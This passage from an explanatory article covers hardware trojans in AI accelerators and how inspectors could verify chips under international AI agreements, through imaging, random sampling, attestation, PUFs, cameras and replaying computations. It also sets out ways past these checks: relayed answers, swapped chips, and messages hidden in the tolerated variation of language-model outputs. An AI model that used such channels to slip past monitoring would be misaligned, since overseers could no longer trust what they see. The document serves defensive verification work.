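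Extra memory is easier to find. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, a May 2026 post on his blog bunniestudios, Huang examined the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip packaged for this kind of inspection. An attacker could hide a few kilobytes of memory that become accessible only after a secret sequence of commands, and software or power measurements would probably not reveal them. But even the smallest separate memory block is unmistakable in an infrared image because of the circuitry it needs around it. Huang could count the columns in each block but not the rows, so an attacker able to customise a block at the foundry might add a row and hide a few dozen bytes, enough for a copy of an encryption key. A commercial laser-scanning microscope gave sharper images of the same chip but still did not show individual memory cells.

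Most of the trojans described earlier are too small for infrared inspection. A2's trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about ten pixels in Huang's sharpest early image, and it replaces a filler cell that also contains structures. A careful comparison might reveal it on an older chip, but it is well below his limit for 22-nanometre chips. Swapped look-alike cells differ in details far finer than the wavelength, and changed dopants leave the reflecting metal unchanged.

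Changes to the wiring can also escape infrared imaging. In his slides, Huang describes a hypothetical edit to the circuit for a cipher that should scramble data in 14 rounds. After the edit, only two rounds affect the result, but the circuit takes the same time and uses about the same power. Decryption still reverses encryption, and the attacker may need to change only some vias. An infrared image would look the same because the number of gates doesn't change. A functional test that compared the output with a correct implementation would expose this trojan, provided the tester could choose the key.

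### Using infrared images to support a self-test

Huang recommends combining the images with scan chains, the test circuits that load bits into a chip's registers and read out the results. These tests are good at checking groups of gates too small for infrared light to resolve. An attacker can pass the test by including an unaltered copy of the circuit that is used only during testing, but the copy takes up space. If the test is complicated enough, any circuit able to fake the results would be large enough to appear in the image.

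In 2023 Huang calculated that at 28 nanometres a test would need to carry only a few extra bits of state to force a visible change. His later limit of a couple of dozen flip-flops at 22 nanometres suggests the test would have to be more demanding. He also hopes to prove formally how much logic an attacker could hide from a given test. The combination works only if the manufacturer lets customers run the tests, and most keep the test patterns secret or permanently disable access after production. It also does little against a trojan that adds no logic and passes the test, such as the power-leak trojan made from changed dopants.

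IRIS also needs bare silicon on the back of the chip, preferably polished, so it doesn't work through plastic packaging. Heavily doped silicon scatters too much of the light. Some of the newest processes deliver power through metal on the back of the chip, which Huang confirms blocks the view entirely. For the most advanced chips, he knows of no reliable non-destructive check other than X-ray ptychography. He therefore suggests keeping the most important keys on a separate security chip, made in an older process and packaged so that its owner can inspect it.

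## What inspecting a sample proves about the other chips

Neither infrared light nor X-rays can yet check every transistor of an advanced processor, so an inspector has to take some of these chips apart and draw conclusions about the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors check "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" against the intended design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists delayering a random sample as one way to establish that hardware matches its disclosed design. Whether a small sample is enough depends mostly on how many of the chips contain the trojan.

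### The chance of missing every modified chip

Suppose a lot, the set of chips the inspector samples from, contains N chips, m of which have a trojan. The inspector picks n chips at random and destroys them. Assume for now that the laboratory always finds the trojan in a sampled chip that has one.

Let C(N, n) be the number of different groups of n chips in a lot of N. Of these groups, C(N − m, n) contain only clean chips. Every group is equally likely, so the chance of missing the trojan is

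P(miss) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

The table applies this to a lot of 10,000 chips. The last column uses a 2023 price of $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI data centres. Baker and colleagues use the same price to estimate the cost of replacing insecure chips.

| Chips with the trojan | Chance that 50 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Value of those samples |
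|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 100 | 60% | 294 | $8.8 million |
| 10 | 95% | 2,588 | $78 million |
| 1 | 99.5% | 9,500 | $285 million |

A single modified chip ends up in the sample with probability n/N, so a 95 percent chance of catching it means destroying 95 percent of the lot. If there are several modified chips but still few compared with N, each one escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, almost independently of the others:

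P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^m

The result therefore depends on the fraction of the lot that the inspector destroys and on the number of modified chips, rather than on their share. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, compare two batches in which 0.05 percent of the chips have a trojan. For a 99 percent chance of catching one, the inspector must destroy about 9 percent of a batch of 100,000, which has 50 modified chips, but about 60 percent of a batch of 10,000, which has only five. (The paper gives 8 and 58 percent, slightly less than the formula yields.)

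Inspectors usually don't know m. They can still work out how large a share of modified chips would be hard to reconcile with a clean sample. In a large lot where a share p of the chips has the trojan, all n samples are clean with a probability of about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 50 clean samples, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 6 percent of the chips have a trojan. In a lot of 10,000, up to about 600 chips could still have one.

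"95 percent confidence" means that a larger share would have produced a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. How likely a trojan is after a clean result also depends on how likely it was before. Veterinarians face the same problem when they certify a herd as free of a disease, and Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives a formula for it. If q is the probability of a trojan before the inspection and D is the chance that the inspection would detect it, the probability after a clean result is

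q(1 − D) / (1 − qD)

Suppose q, the probability before inspection that the trojan exists, is 10 percent. If the trojan would be in every chip and the inspection has a 95 percent chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.55 percent. If it would be in only one of 10,000 chips, 50 clean samples lower the probability to 9.95 percent.

### When the laboratory overlooks the trojan

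Let s be the sensitivity, the chance that the laboratory finds the trojan in a modified chip that it takes apart. The sample may contain any number j of modified chips, and the laboratory overlooks all of them with probability (1 − s)^j. Green, in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, adds up all the possibilities. When there are no false alarms, his formula for the chance of missing the trojan reduces to

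P(miss) = Σ [C(m, j) × C(N − m, n − j) / C(N, n)] × (1 − s)^j

Sergeant's approximation is simpler when only a few chips are modified. The laboratory finds each of the m modified chips with probability s × n/N, so P(miss) is about (1 − sn/N)^m. If 100 chips in a lot of 10,000 contain a trojan and the laboratory samples 50, the chance of missing it rises from 60 percent with perfect sensitivity to 78 percent with a sensitivity of one half.

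If every chip has the trojan, the chance of missing it is (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance of detecting it in a single chip and n is the number of chips inspected. This chance shrinks quickly as n grows, but the calculation assumes that the laboratory's misses are independent and that it knows s. The results of the blind test by Puschner and colleagues, for example, were consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent for replaced cells at 28 nanometres.

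Green handles such uncertainty by treating the sensitivity as a random quantity. The next table applies this idea to a trojan present in every chip. The average sensitivity is 50 percent in all three columns, but each column assumes a different distribution. In the middle column, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and averaging (1 − s)^n over these values gives 1/(n + 1). In the last column, the laboratory always detects half of all possible trojans and never detects the other half.

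| Chips destroyed | Independent misses, s = 50% | s unknown | Half of all trojans invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 2% | 50% |

Look-alike cells with identical vias belong in the last column if the laboratory relies on images of the vias. After a few chips pass inspection, the laboratory would learn more by examining the next one with a different method than by using the same method again.

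### Changes in every chip and changes in a few

Which row of the first table applies depends largely on the attacker. A dishonest employee who alters the layout file before the foundry makes the masks changes every chip. Sampling works very well against this, so the inspector can focus on examining a few chips thoroughly.

Even a few chips can take weeks to inspect, so Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the layers in parallel. A laboratory could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, remove the material above that layer, and photograph all the copies at once. For a processor with 15 layers, this uses up 15 chips instead of one.

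The 15 images together show the design that the chips share, but the laboratory did not completely inspect any one chip. If only one of the 15 chips had a trojan, and the trojan was visible in only one layer, the chance that the laboratory had photographed that layer on that chip would be one in 15. The shortcut is therefore well suited to finding changes in the masks but is very little help in finding changes to individual chips.

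A foundry that expects sampling can make most of the chips from the correct masks and a few from altered ones. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes this attack on a batch of at least 100 chips for bank login cards. The foundry doesn't need to track which cards have the trojan, since any of them could bring in money. Ashok and colleagues expect a foundry to do this if the gain exceeds the cost of the extra masks.

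A full set of masks for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, which would deter many criminals but not a state with an important target. The attacker also needs new masks only for the layers that change, which for the trojans that Becker and colleagues designed means only the dopant masks. Keeping the attack secret may be harder than paying for it. Dorschel and colleagues left altered masks and wafer processing out of their threat model partly because such attacks often require noticeable departures from normal practice or wider collusion. Sampling is still useful because it forces an attacker who could have changed one file alone to organise something more conspicuous.

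The smallest convenient unit for such an attack is a wafer. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, so it has room for at most 88 processors of 800 square millimetres. Perhaps 60 of them are usable, because the round edge cuts through some and others have defects. If one wafer in a lot of 10,000 processors was made with the altered masks, a random sample of 50 processors would include none from that wafer 74 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of including at least one would require a sample of 486.

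An inspector who knew which wafer each processor came from could do better by inspecting one from each wafer. This would use up about 167 processors, but the sample would be certain to include one from the altered wafer, and a perfect inspection would detect the alteration. However, the foundry keeps the records that match chips to wafers, and could falsify them if it were dishonest.

Altering individual chips after production is much harder. Engineers do use focused ion beams to cut and reconnect wires on individual prototypes, so Ashok and colleagues slightly overstate the difficulty when they write that nobody can insert a trojan into a chip once it is in its package. But engineers can't add transistors this way, and the work leaves marks.

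Replacing a chip is easier than editing it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) mentions companies that package chips or personalise them (store individual data such as keys on them) as possible attackers. These companies handle chips one at a time, so they can choose which ones to swap.

The thieves who replaced the microcontroller in Trezor wallets needed only an ordinary chip with their own software on it. An attacker replacing a large AI processor would need a second version that performs equally well, which only a few foundries could make. The attacker would therefore probably need altered masks as well as access to the shipment.

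### Who picks the samples

The formulas above assume that each chip in the lot is equally likely to be in the sample. If the seller provides the samples and knows which chips have the trojan, all the samples will be clean. The chance of detection is then zero, however many chips the laboratory destroys.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and that the data centre's operator then give them access to those chips. Inspections should often come at short notice, so that the operator has no time to cover anything up. Inspectors should also choose the sample after delivery, because a seller who knew the chosen identifiers before shipping could assign them to clean chips and the rest to modified ones. The list of identifiers must cover every chip, since inspectors can't choose one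 that is missing from it.

Nuclear inspectors have a related problem with their instruments. A country may let them measure a warhead component only with equipment inside its own facility, and it won't let the equipment leave afterwards, in case it contains secrets. The inspectors then have to trust a device that the other side has held. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) says that each side wants to be the last to have the device.

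In the proposed solution, both sides first develop a design together. The host country checks several copies for anything that could leak secrets and presents them to the inspectors. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one other to take home, where they can dismantle it. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

This procedure works only if neither copy changes after selection. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that people often treat random selection as a panacea, although it replaces the problem of examining a device on site with that of keeping track of two devices. The copy that remains in the host's facility is especially hard to track. Small components such as processors are easier to take home and examine, but also easier to lose track of.

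### Average risk and the risk to a chosen victim

The inspectors in this scheme choose the copy they will use as well as the one they dismantle. This matters a great deal for chips. Suppose a buyer draws one chip at random for use and n others for destruction, from a large lot in which a share p of the chips has the trojan. The attacker succeeds if the chip in use is modified and all the samples are clean. With perfect inspection, the probability of this is

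p(1 − p)^n

Raising p makes the buyer more likely to get a modified chip, but it also makes the laboratory more likely to find one. The attacker's chance of success is highest at p = 1/(n + 1), where the derivative is zero. That maximum is 25 percent with one sample, 3.5 percent with ten, and 0.7 percent with 50.

An attacker who decides which chip the buyer gets needs only one modified chip in the lot of 10,000, which goes to the intended victim. The laboratory misses this chip 99.5 percent of the time if it draws its 50 samples before the delivery, and always misses it if it draws them afterwards from the other 9,999 chips. The average risk per chip is one in 10,000 in both cases, but this average describes the risk to a buyer who gets a random chip. A bank that issues thousands of cards might reasonably rely on it, but a buyer with a powerful enemy can't.

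Drawing the chip for use at random therefore protects a buyer far better than inspecting a sample alone, and it costs nothing extra. However, the buyer must be able to tell that the chip in use is still the one that was drawn. The draw also makes no difference if the laboratory can't detect a trojan, because the attacker can then put it into every chip.

### Adding a test of every chip

Because sampling is unlikely to catch a single modified chip, Wu and colleagues conclude that inspectors need non-destructive methods when an attacker has changed only a few chips or the batch is small. One such method, fingerprinting, can cover the entire lot.

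Let β be the fingerprint's false-negative rate, the chance that a modified chip passes. For independent checks, Sergeant multiplies the chances of missing. If the laboratory fingerprints the whole lot and then destroys a random sample, the chance that neither check reveals a single modified chip is about

(1 − ns/N) × β

This probability includes cases where the laboratory destroys the modified chip without noticing the trojan. A destroyed chip cannot go into service, so the chance that the modified chip enters service undetected is slightly lower, (1 − n/N) × β.

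In the earlier power example, comparing two halves of a test gave a β of 14 percent. With 50 samples from a lot of 10,000 and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the combined figure is 0.996 × 0.14, or 13.9 percent, so nearly all the detection comes from the fingerprint. With a trojan a tenth as large, β was 99.5 percent, and the combined figure is 99.1 percent.

For a trojan in the masks, the methods swap roles, because β is close to 1 when the reference chips contain the trojan too.

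If an attacker puts a trojan in only a few chips, the clean majority can serve as a reference. Ashok and colleagues used this by recording the magnetic fields of the currents inside FPGAs with a diamond sensor. Software then sorted the images into groups without labels showing which ones came from a configuration with a trojan. It could separate images with and without a trojan if the trigger made up at least 0.5 percent of the logic. The A2 trojan's share of its processor was about 250 times smaller than that, and Ashok and colleagues excluded analog and dopant trojans from their study.

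Fingerprints can also help the laboratory decide which chips to destroy. In the power example, the test raised a false alarm for 0.135 percent of clean chips, or about 14 in a lot of 10,000. If the laboratory delayered every chip that raised an alarm, it would destroy about 15 chips, and the modified one would be among them 86 percent of the time. A random sample of 50 chips would include the modified one 0.5 percent of the time. The laboratory would still need a few random samples to look for changes that all the chips share.

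Wu and colleagues designed chips that check their own outputs while they run. Extra circuits calculate check bits for each result, using a code that the owner sets after manufacture so that the foundry can't know it in advance. In general-purpose processors, this more than doubled the chip area. The checks detect only trojans that produce wrong values, so they would miss a trojan that leaks a key through power consumption.

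The formula for the combined checks applies only if the modified chip was in the lot when the laboratory drew its sample. If the attacker substitutes it later but before the fingerprint test, the sample cannot include it, so the chance of escape is β. A chip substituted after the fingerprint test escapes both checks.

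## From an inspected lot to the chip a counterpart's agent runs on

A chip's owner has the best opportunity to swap it after the last check. Suppose party B runs an AI agent in its own data centre, and party A has to negotiate with that agent. A wants assurance that the accelerator, the processor that does the agent's computing, is unmodified. A laboratory has taken apart a random sample of accelerators of the same model and found no trojan. To conclude that B's accelerator is clean too, and that this settles the matter, A has to accept seven premises:

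- The layout file is honest, and A has access to it.
- The inspection would have revealed the change.
- The sample speaks for the lot.
- B's accelerator came from that lot.
- Nobody has altered it since.
- The agent's outputs come from this accelerator.
- The memory, network and management chips around it are sound too.

Imaging and sampling support only the premises about the inspection and the sample. Suppose A gives each of the seven premises a 95 percent chance of holding if the ones above it hold. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. If A destroys enough chips to be 99.9 percent sure about the lot, that chance rises only to 73 percent. Even that is optimistic, because an attacker will look for the weakest premise and target it.

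### Whether the layout file is honest

Chip designers guard their layout files. Baker and colleagues list several ways around this. The designer could publish the design, A could insist on a designer and a foundry that it trusts, or the designer could disclose the file through technology that keeps it confidential. They add that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. The confidential route is circular unless A has some other reason to trust the chips that the technology runs on.

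Even with the file, A learns only whether the foundry built what the designer drew. If A also distrusts the designer, it has to reconstruct the circuit from the layout and check that this circuit does what the specification says and nothing else. A could instead rerun the design software and compare the results, but the software does not always produce the same layout twice, and a single large design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the original design code as an open research problem. Using a well-reviewed open-source security circuit offers limited help, because a dishonest designer could include it as a decoy while another circuit performs its function.

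A neutral laboratory could see the file on A's behalf. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, propose independent verification authorities of this kind. A then has to trust the laboratory to be honest and diligent, which is hard to check because nobody can repeat a destructive test on the same chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a workshop of cryptography researchers, suggests slipping deliberately modified chips into the sample to see whether the laboratory reports them. The manufacturer would have to make these chips, which gives it a new opportunity to cheat. The participants also considered stopping the analysis halfway and keeping the remains as evidence, but nobody could then prove which chip the remains came from.

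### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

A public dispute in 2025 showed that a denial settles little when the buyer can't check the design. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that on 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator the company had created for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier.

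According to TRT World, the regulator said that US AI experts had revealed "mature" technologies for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator also referred to US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* links this demand to the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

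NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, CTV News reported. The company's longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also rejects proposals to add such controls in future. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The statement cites internal testing, independent validation and compliance with security standards as grounds for trust, but it doesn't offer layout files or an inspection of chips.

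Delayering would have been a poor way to settle the matter. Chinese laboratories could have bought H20s and taken them apart, but if NVIDIA had deliberately added a shutdown circuit, it would also be in the layout file, and comparing the chip with the file would show no mismatch. If the shutdown function were in the firmware, the chip's built-in software, the circuit might look ordinary. The regulator would have needed the design, the firmware, and engineers who could understand both.

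The dispute also points to a difficulty for agreements between states. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists remote deactivation as a possible feature of AI chips, which would let an international council disable them if it can't verify compliance. A might regard this as a safeguard, but B would have the same objection China raised about the H20.

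### What a device key proves

Even if A has an honest layout and a clean sample, it still has to connect B's accelerator to the inspected lot. Manufacturers already give many chips an identity for a related purpose, attestation. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains how it works. During production, the manufacturer collects a public key for each chip, and the chip holds the matching secret key. When the chip starts, a small circuit called the root of trust checks the firmware and produces a signed report. A service compares the signature with its database of public keys and issues a certificate if the firmware is approved. According to dotmagazine (2026), NVIDIA's accelerators sign with an identity burned into the silicon, and NVIDIA's own service can check the report.

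To make sure that the report is new, A sends a random number r. In simplified form, the chip answers with

σ = Sign(sk, r, h)

where sk is the secret key and h is a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes if the firmware does. A valid σ shows that something with access to sk has just signed r and h. If the root of trust works properly, it also shows which firmware the chip loaded.

The formula does not depend on the rest of the circuit. A chip with the A2 trojan would sign exactly as a clean one does, because the extra cell next to the privilege bit changes neither the key nor the firmware. If the trojan is in the masks, every infected chip also receives a valid key at the factory, and the database lists it as genuine.

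The key may not even be in the chip A has in mind, because the manufacturer could have kept a copy or an attacker could have extracted it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone with an extracted key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such security features as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for attestation and for shielding data from a computer's operator.

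Malicious firmware could also produce a false report about itself. Baker and colleagues suggest delayering and scanning the memory that holds the first code a chip runs. This would destroy the chip, so A would again have to rely on a sample.

### Identity from manufacturing differences

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, identifies a chip by small manufacturing differences. One common type compares the delays of pairs of wires that are identical in the layout. Which wire in a pair is slightly faster determines whether that pair gives a 0 or a 1. A records the chip's responses to a set of challenges and later checks whether the chip still gives them.

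Noise flips a few bits each time, so A has to tolerate some errors. Suppose a response has 128 bits and the right chip gets each bit wrong 5 percent of the time, or about six errors on average. Another chip's bits would match only by chance, so about 64 would be wrong. If A accepts up to 30 errors, another chip passes less than once in a billion attempts, and the right chip practically never fails.

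That is strong evidence of identity, but only for the PUF. Its wires take up a tiny part of the chip, and a trojan elsewhere leaves their delays almost unchanged. Despite the word "unclonable" in the name, attackers who collect enough responses can also build software models of some types of PUF. Recording the power use of the whole chip would cover more of the circuit, but process variation would limit the sensitivity.

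A PUF is most useful if A records the responses itself, for every chip in the lot, before anyone draws the sample. A match then links B's accelerator to the lot that the laboratory sampled. Stored keys are weaker because the manufacturer may cooperate with B. It could make an extra chip from altered masks and give it the key of a clean chip on A's list, but it could not reproduce that chip's manufacturing differences. The workshop notes treat collusion between manufacturer and operator as a central problem, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) covers collusion more generally.

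Flashbots counts up to ten parties who may have access to a chip before its delivery, so responses recorded on arrival at the data centre cannot show what happened to it on the way. An accelerator's package also contains several pieces of silicon, and a PUF or a key identifies only one of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, mention substituting a piece inside the package as one of the attacks that Ilhan and colleagues identified.

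### Relayed answers

B can pass every identity test by keeping the genuine accelerator elsewhere and running the agent on a modified one. When A sends a challenge, B's computer forwards it to the genuine chip and returns the answer. The signature is valid and the PUF responses are correct because the genuine chip produced them.

A can limit this by measuring how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about v = 200,000 kilometres per second. If the answer takes a time T and the chip needs at least T₀ to compute it, the chip can be no further away than

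d = v(T − T₀) / 2

If one millisecond of the response time is left for the signal to travel, the chip is within 100 kilometres. Timing can therefore help establish which country a chip is in, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which servers around the world measure a chip's response time. Timing can't show which rack the chip is in, because a relay to a chip two metres away adds only 20 billionths of a second, much less than the usual variation in the time a chip takes to compute a signature.

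An inspector in the room can unplug the network and connect directly to the accelerator. B would then have to hide the genuine chip on the same circuit board or keep a radio link to it, and a physical search could find either. The inspector also has to repeat the test, because B can reconnect the modified chip after the inspector leaves.

### Seals, cameras and spare parts

Between visits, A has to rely on custody, which means tracking who could reach the chip. Enforcing export controls involves a simpler version of this problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes using live video to check that restricted chips are where their owner says they are. It suggests serial numbers as a first screen and attestation by a powered-on chip as confirmation. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, so attestation adds a good deal of assurance, but neither step examines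 the circuit.

The same source cites two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts surveillance cameras in housings that reveal tampering, to watch nuclear material without keeping an inspector on site. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors install cameras aimed at the chips in a data centre and jointly monitor its entrances, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at certain missile plants under the START treaty.

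A seal on the server can show that someone has opened it, provided the intruder couldn't repair or replace the seal. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centres, treats seals and PUFs as useful extra layers but never as the only protection. One reason is that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica and try the real seal only when the method works reliably. Cankaya therefore also calls for cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds.

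Accelerators are harder to keep in custody than a sealed container of uranium because they need maintenance. Cankaya and colleagues cite a training run at Meta with 16,384 accelerators, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Not every interruption means a new accelerator, but a large data centre replaces parts all the time, and each repair is an opportunity for a swap. A would need to keep spare accelerators from the sampled lot under joint seal and have someone watch their installation.

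### Taking away the chip that did the work

With repeat visits, A could wait until the agent has finished a task, then demand the accelerator that did the work and send it to the laboratory. Sampling before delivery doesn't allow this check. Cankaya proposes something similar for the optical parts of a monitoring system, which should be easy to exchange so that inspectors can take them away with almost no notice.

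Suppose A demands the accelerator after 5 percent of tasks, chosen at random, and the laboratory finds 80 percent of trojans. If the agent always runs on a modified chip, A has a 4 percent chance of discovering this after any one task. Over 50 tasks the chance is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

On average this uses up two or three accelerators, worth about $75,000 at $30,000 each. Finding one modified chip in a lot of 10,000 with similar confidence would mean destroying nearly the whole lot. A needs far fewer chips here because it now draws from the ones B actually used.

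B must not learn of the demand before the task begins or be able to swap the accelerator before A's inspectors reach it, so the scheme still needs cameras on the rack. B may also refuse to hand over a chip that holds its encryption keys. If B uses the modified chip for only one important task, the chance of discovery returns to 4 percent.

### Checking the outputs instead of the chip

A also has to know that the agent's output comes from the accelerator it has checked. Baker and colleagues describe certificates in which an accelerator signs a statement that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The signature would connect the output to the chip's key, but a trojan that controls the signing circuit could make it sign a false statement.

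Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this dependence. They propose putting a device on the data centre's links to the outside world to compute hashes of all the traffic. B keeps the traffic, and A receives only the hashes. Later, A can pick a hash and demand that B produce the matching data in a protected facility, where other computers repeat the agent's computation and compare the result.

Neither side needs to trust the other's processors for the recording. A glass splitter in the fibre sends B a copy of every hash on its way to A, so B can recompute each one and make sure nothing else leaves the building. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no logic. Cankaya's related design applies the same idea to the repeated computation. Each side runs it on computers it trusts, and the facility releases a result only if the two sides' results match.

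Random challenges follow the same arithmetic as random samples of chips. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching a false record when 0.1 percent of records are false. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. But A knows which of the agent's answers mattered to it, and because repeating a computation destroys nothing, it can challenge exactly those answers. It could never check them by dismantling other chips.

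This approach shows that the declared model would have given the recorded answer. It would expose a trojan that changed the answer, unless the computers that repeated the work had the same trojan. It would miss a trojan that leaked secrets without changing the expected output. Some secrets could also leak through the output, because computers do not always reproduce a language model's text exactly, and an attacker can hide messages in the differences that the check tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster could leak tens of megabits per second this way. At ten megabits per second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 26 microseconds.

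The hashes also cover only the monitored links, which traffic can bypass if B has an undeclared cable or radio transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building against this and leave the method to others.

### The other chips in the server

An accelerator takes its instructions from a general-purpose processor, keeps the model in separate memory chips and sends its results through a network chip. Servers usually also have a management chip that lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. A trojan in any of these other chips could alter what the agent receives or sends, even if the accelerator works correctly.

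According to dotmagazine, NVIDIA's accelerators can encrypt the data that travels between them and the rest of the server. This protects the data in transit, but not from a compromised chip that holds the key. In servers with Google's own accelerators, a separate security chip called Titan provides the attestation for the whole machine, so A would have to inspect samples of Titan too.

If ten types of chip could affect the agent's outputs, A needs ten layout files and ten sets of samples. Ilhan and colleagues suggest setting the level of assurance by how critical each chip is, because no single technique gives enough protection. A might put the accelerator and the chips that hold keys in the strictest group, and use encryption to make the network chip less critical.

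*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a way to shorten the list. Data centres would contain special-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified would run confidential checks. Small chips with one simple job are much easier to inspect than a large accelerator, because a designer can use an older process and a laboratory can image the whole circuit in days.

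### What the treaty proposals rely on

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly put people and physical security ahead of chip inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Seven would use on-site inspectors to check what chips are doing, six would allow inspections on demand, and five would install tamper-proof cameras. Only four would use mechanisms built into the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes data centre inspections as deployable now. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits that puts destructive testing of hardware samples at the highest level. The researchers who proposed that scheme called its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run, but they too class delayering samples as ambitious, and they warn that replacing accelerators whose security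 is flawed could involve millions of chips.

Cankaya goes furthest and advises researchers to give very low priority to accelerators that two rival states could both trust. In his design, neither side ever trusts a processor it did not make at home, even after an inspection. He points out that arms-control researchers spent three decades on electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His other evidence is weaker. He writes that changed dopants are nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy, but Sugawara and colleagues had already used an electron microscope to make them visible. The practical obstacles to searching a whole accelerator still support his advice.

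### When partial assurance is enough

A doesn't always need proof. Cankaya's argument for partial assurance starts from a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a cheater wants to remain undiscovered. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G

where p is the probability of discovery, L is the cheater's loss if that happens, and G is the expected gain.

For a manufacturer that puts a trojan in every chip, L is very large. Suppose discovery would cost it $100 billion in business and the trojan is worth $1 billion. Any chance of discovery above 1 percent would then deter it, and for most trojans that add circuitry, a competent inspection of a single chip should have a much higher chance of success than that. The risk also grows with time, because the manufacturer can't remove the trojan with an update, and a laboratory with a better microscope could find it ten years later in any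 of the chips sold.

Inspection also raises the attacker's costs, because getting past it may require a second set of masks and more accomplices. That may be enough assurance for two companies whose agents negotiate ordinary supply contracts, since attacking the software would be much cheaper.

The calculation changes if B modifies one chip for one purpose. Inspecting 50 of 10,000 chips before delivery gives A a 0.5 percent chance of finding it, and B can destroy the chip after using it. If the agent is negotiating limits on weapons, B's gain, G, may be enormous. In the earlier example, surprise removal of the working accelerator raises p, the chance of detection, to 4 percent, so deterring B would still require a loss more than 25 times its potential gain.

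B's loss also depends on whether anyone believes A. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off a discovery as a malfunction. A physical trojan is harder to explain away than a wrong hash, but B could blame the foundry or accuse A's laboratory of inventing the result. Other laboratories can check the result on their own chips if every chip has the trojan, but if only one chip was modified, they have only the pictures and whatever the first laboratory has left of it. Both sides would therefore have to agree beforehand on who witnesses the removal, who keeps the remains and how an investigation proceeds.

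If these methods don't give enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the AI hardware off and inspectors to continually verify that it stays off.
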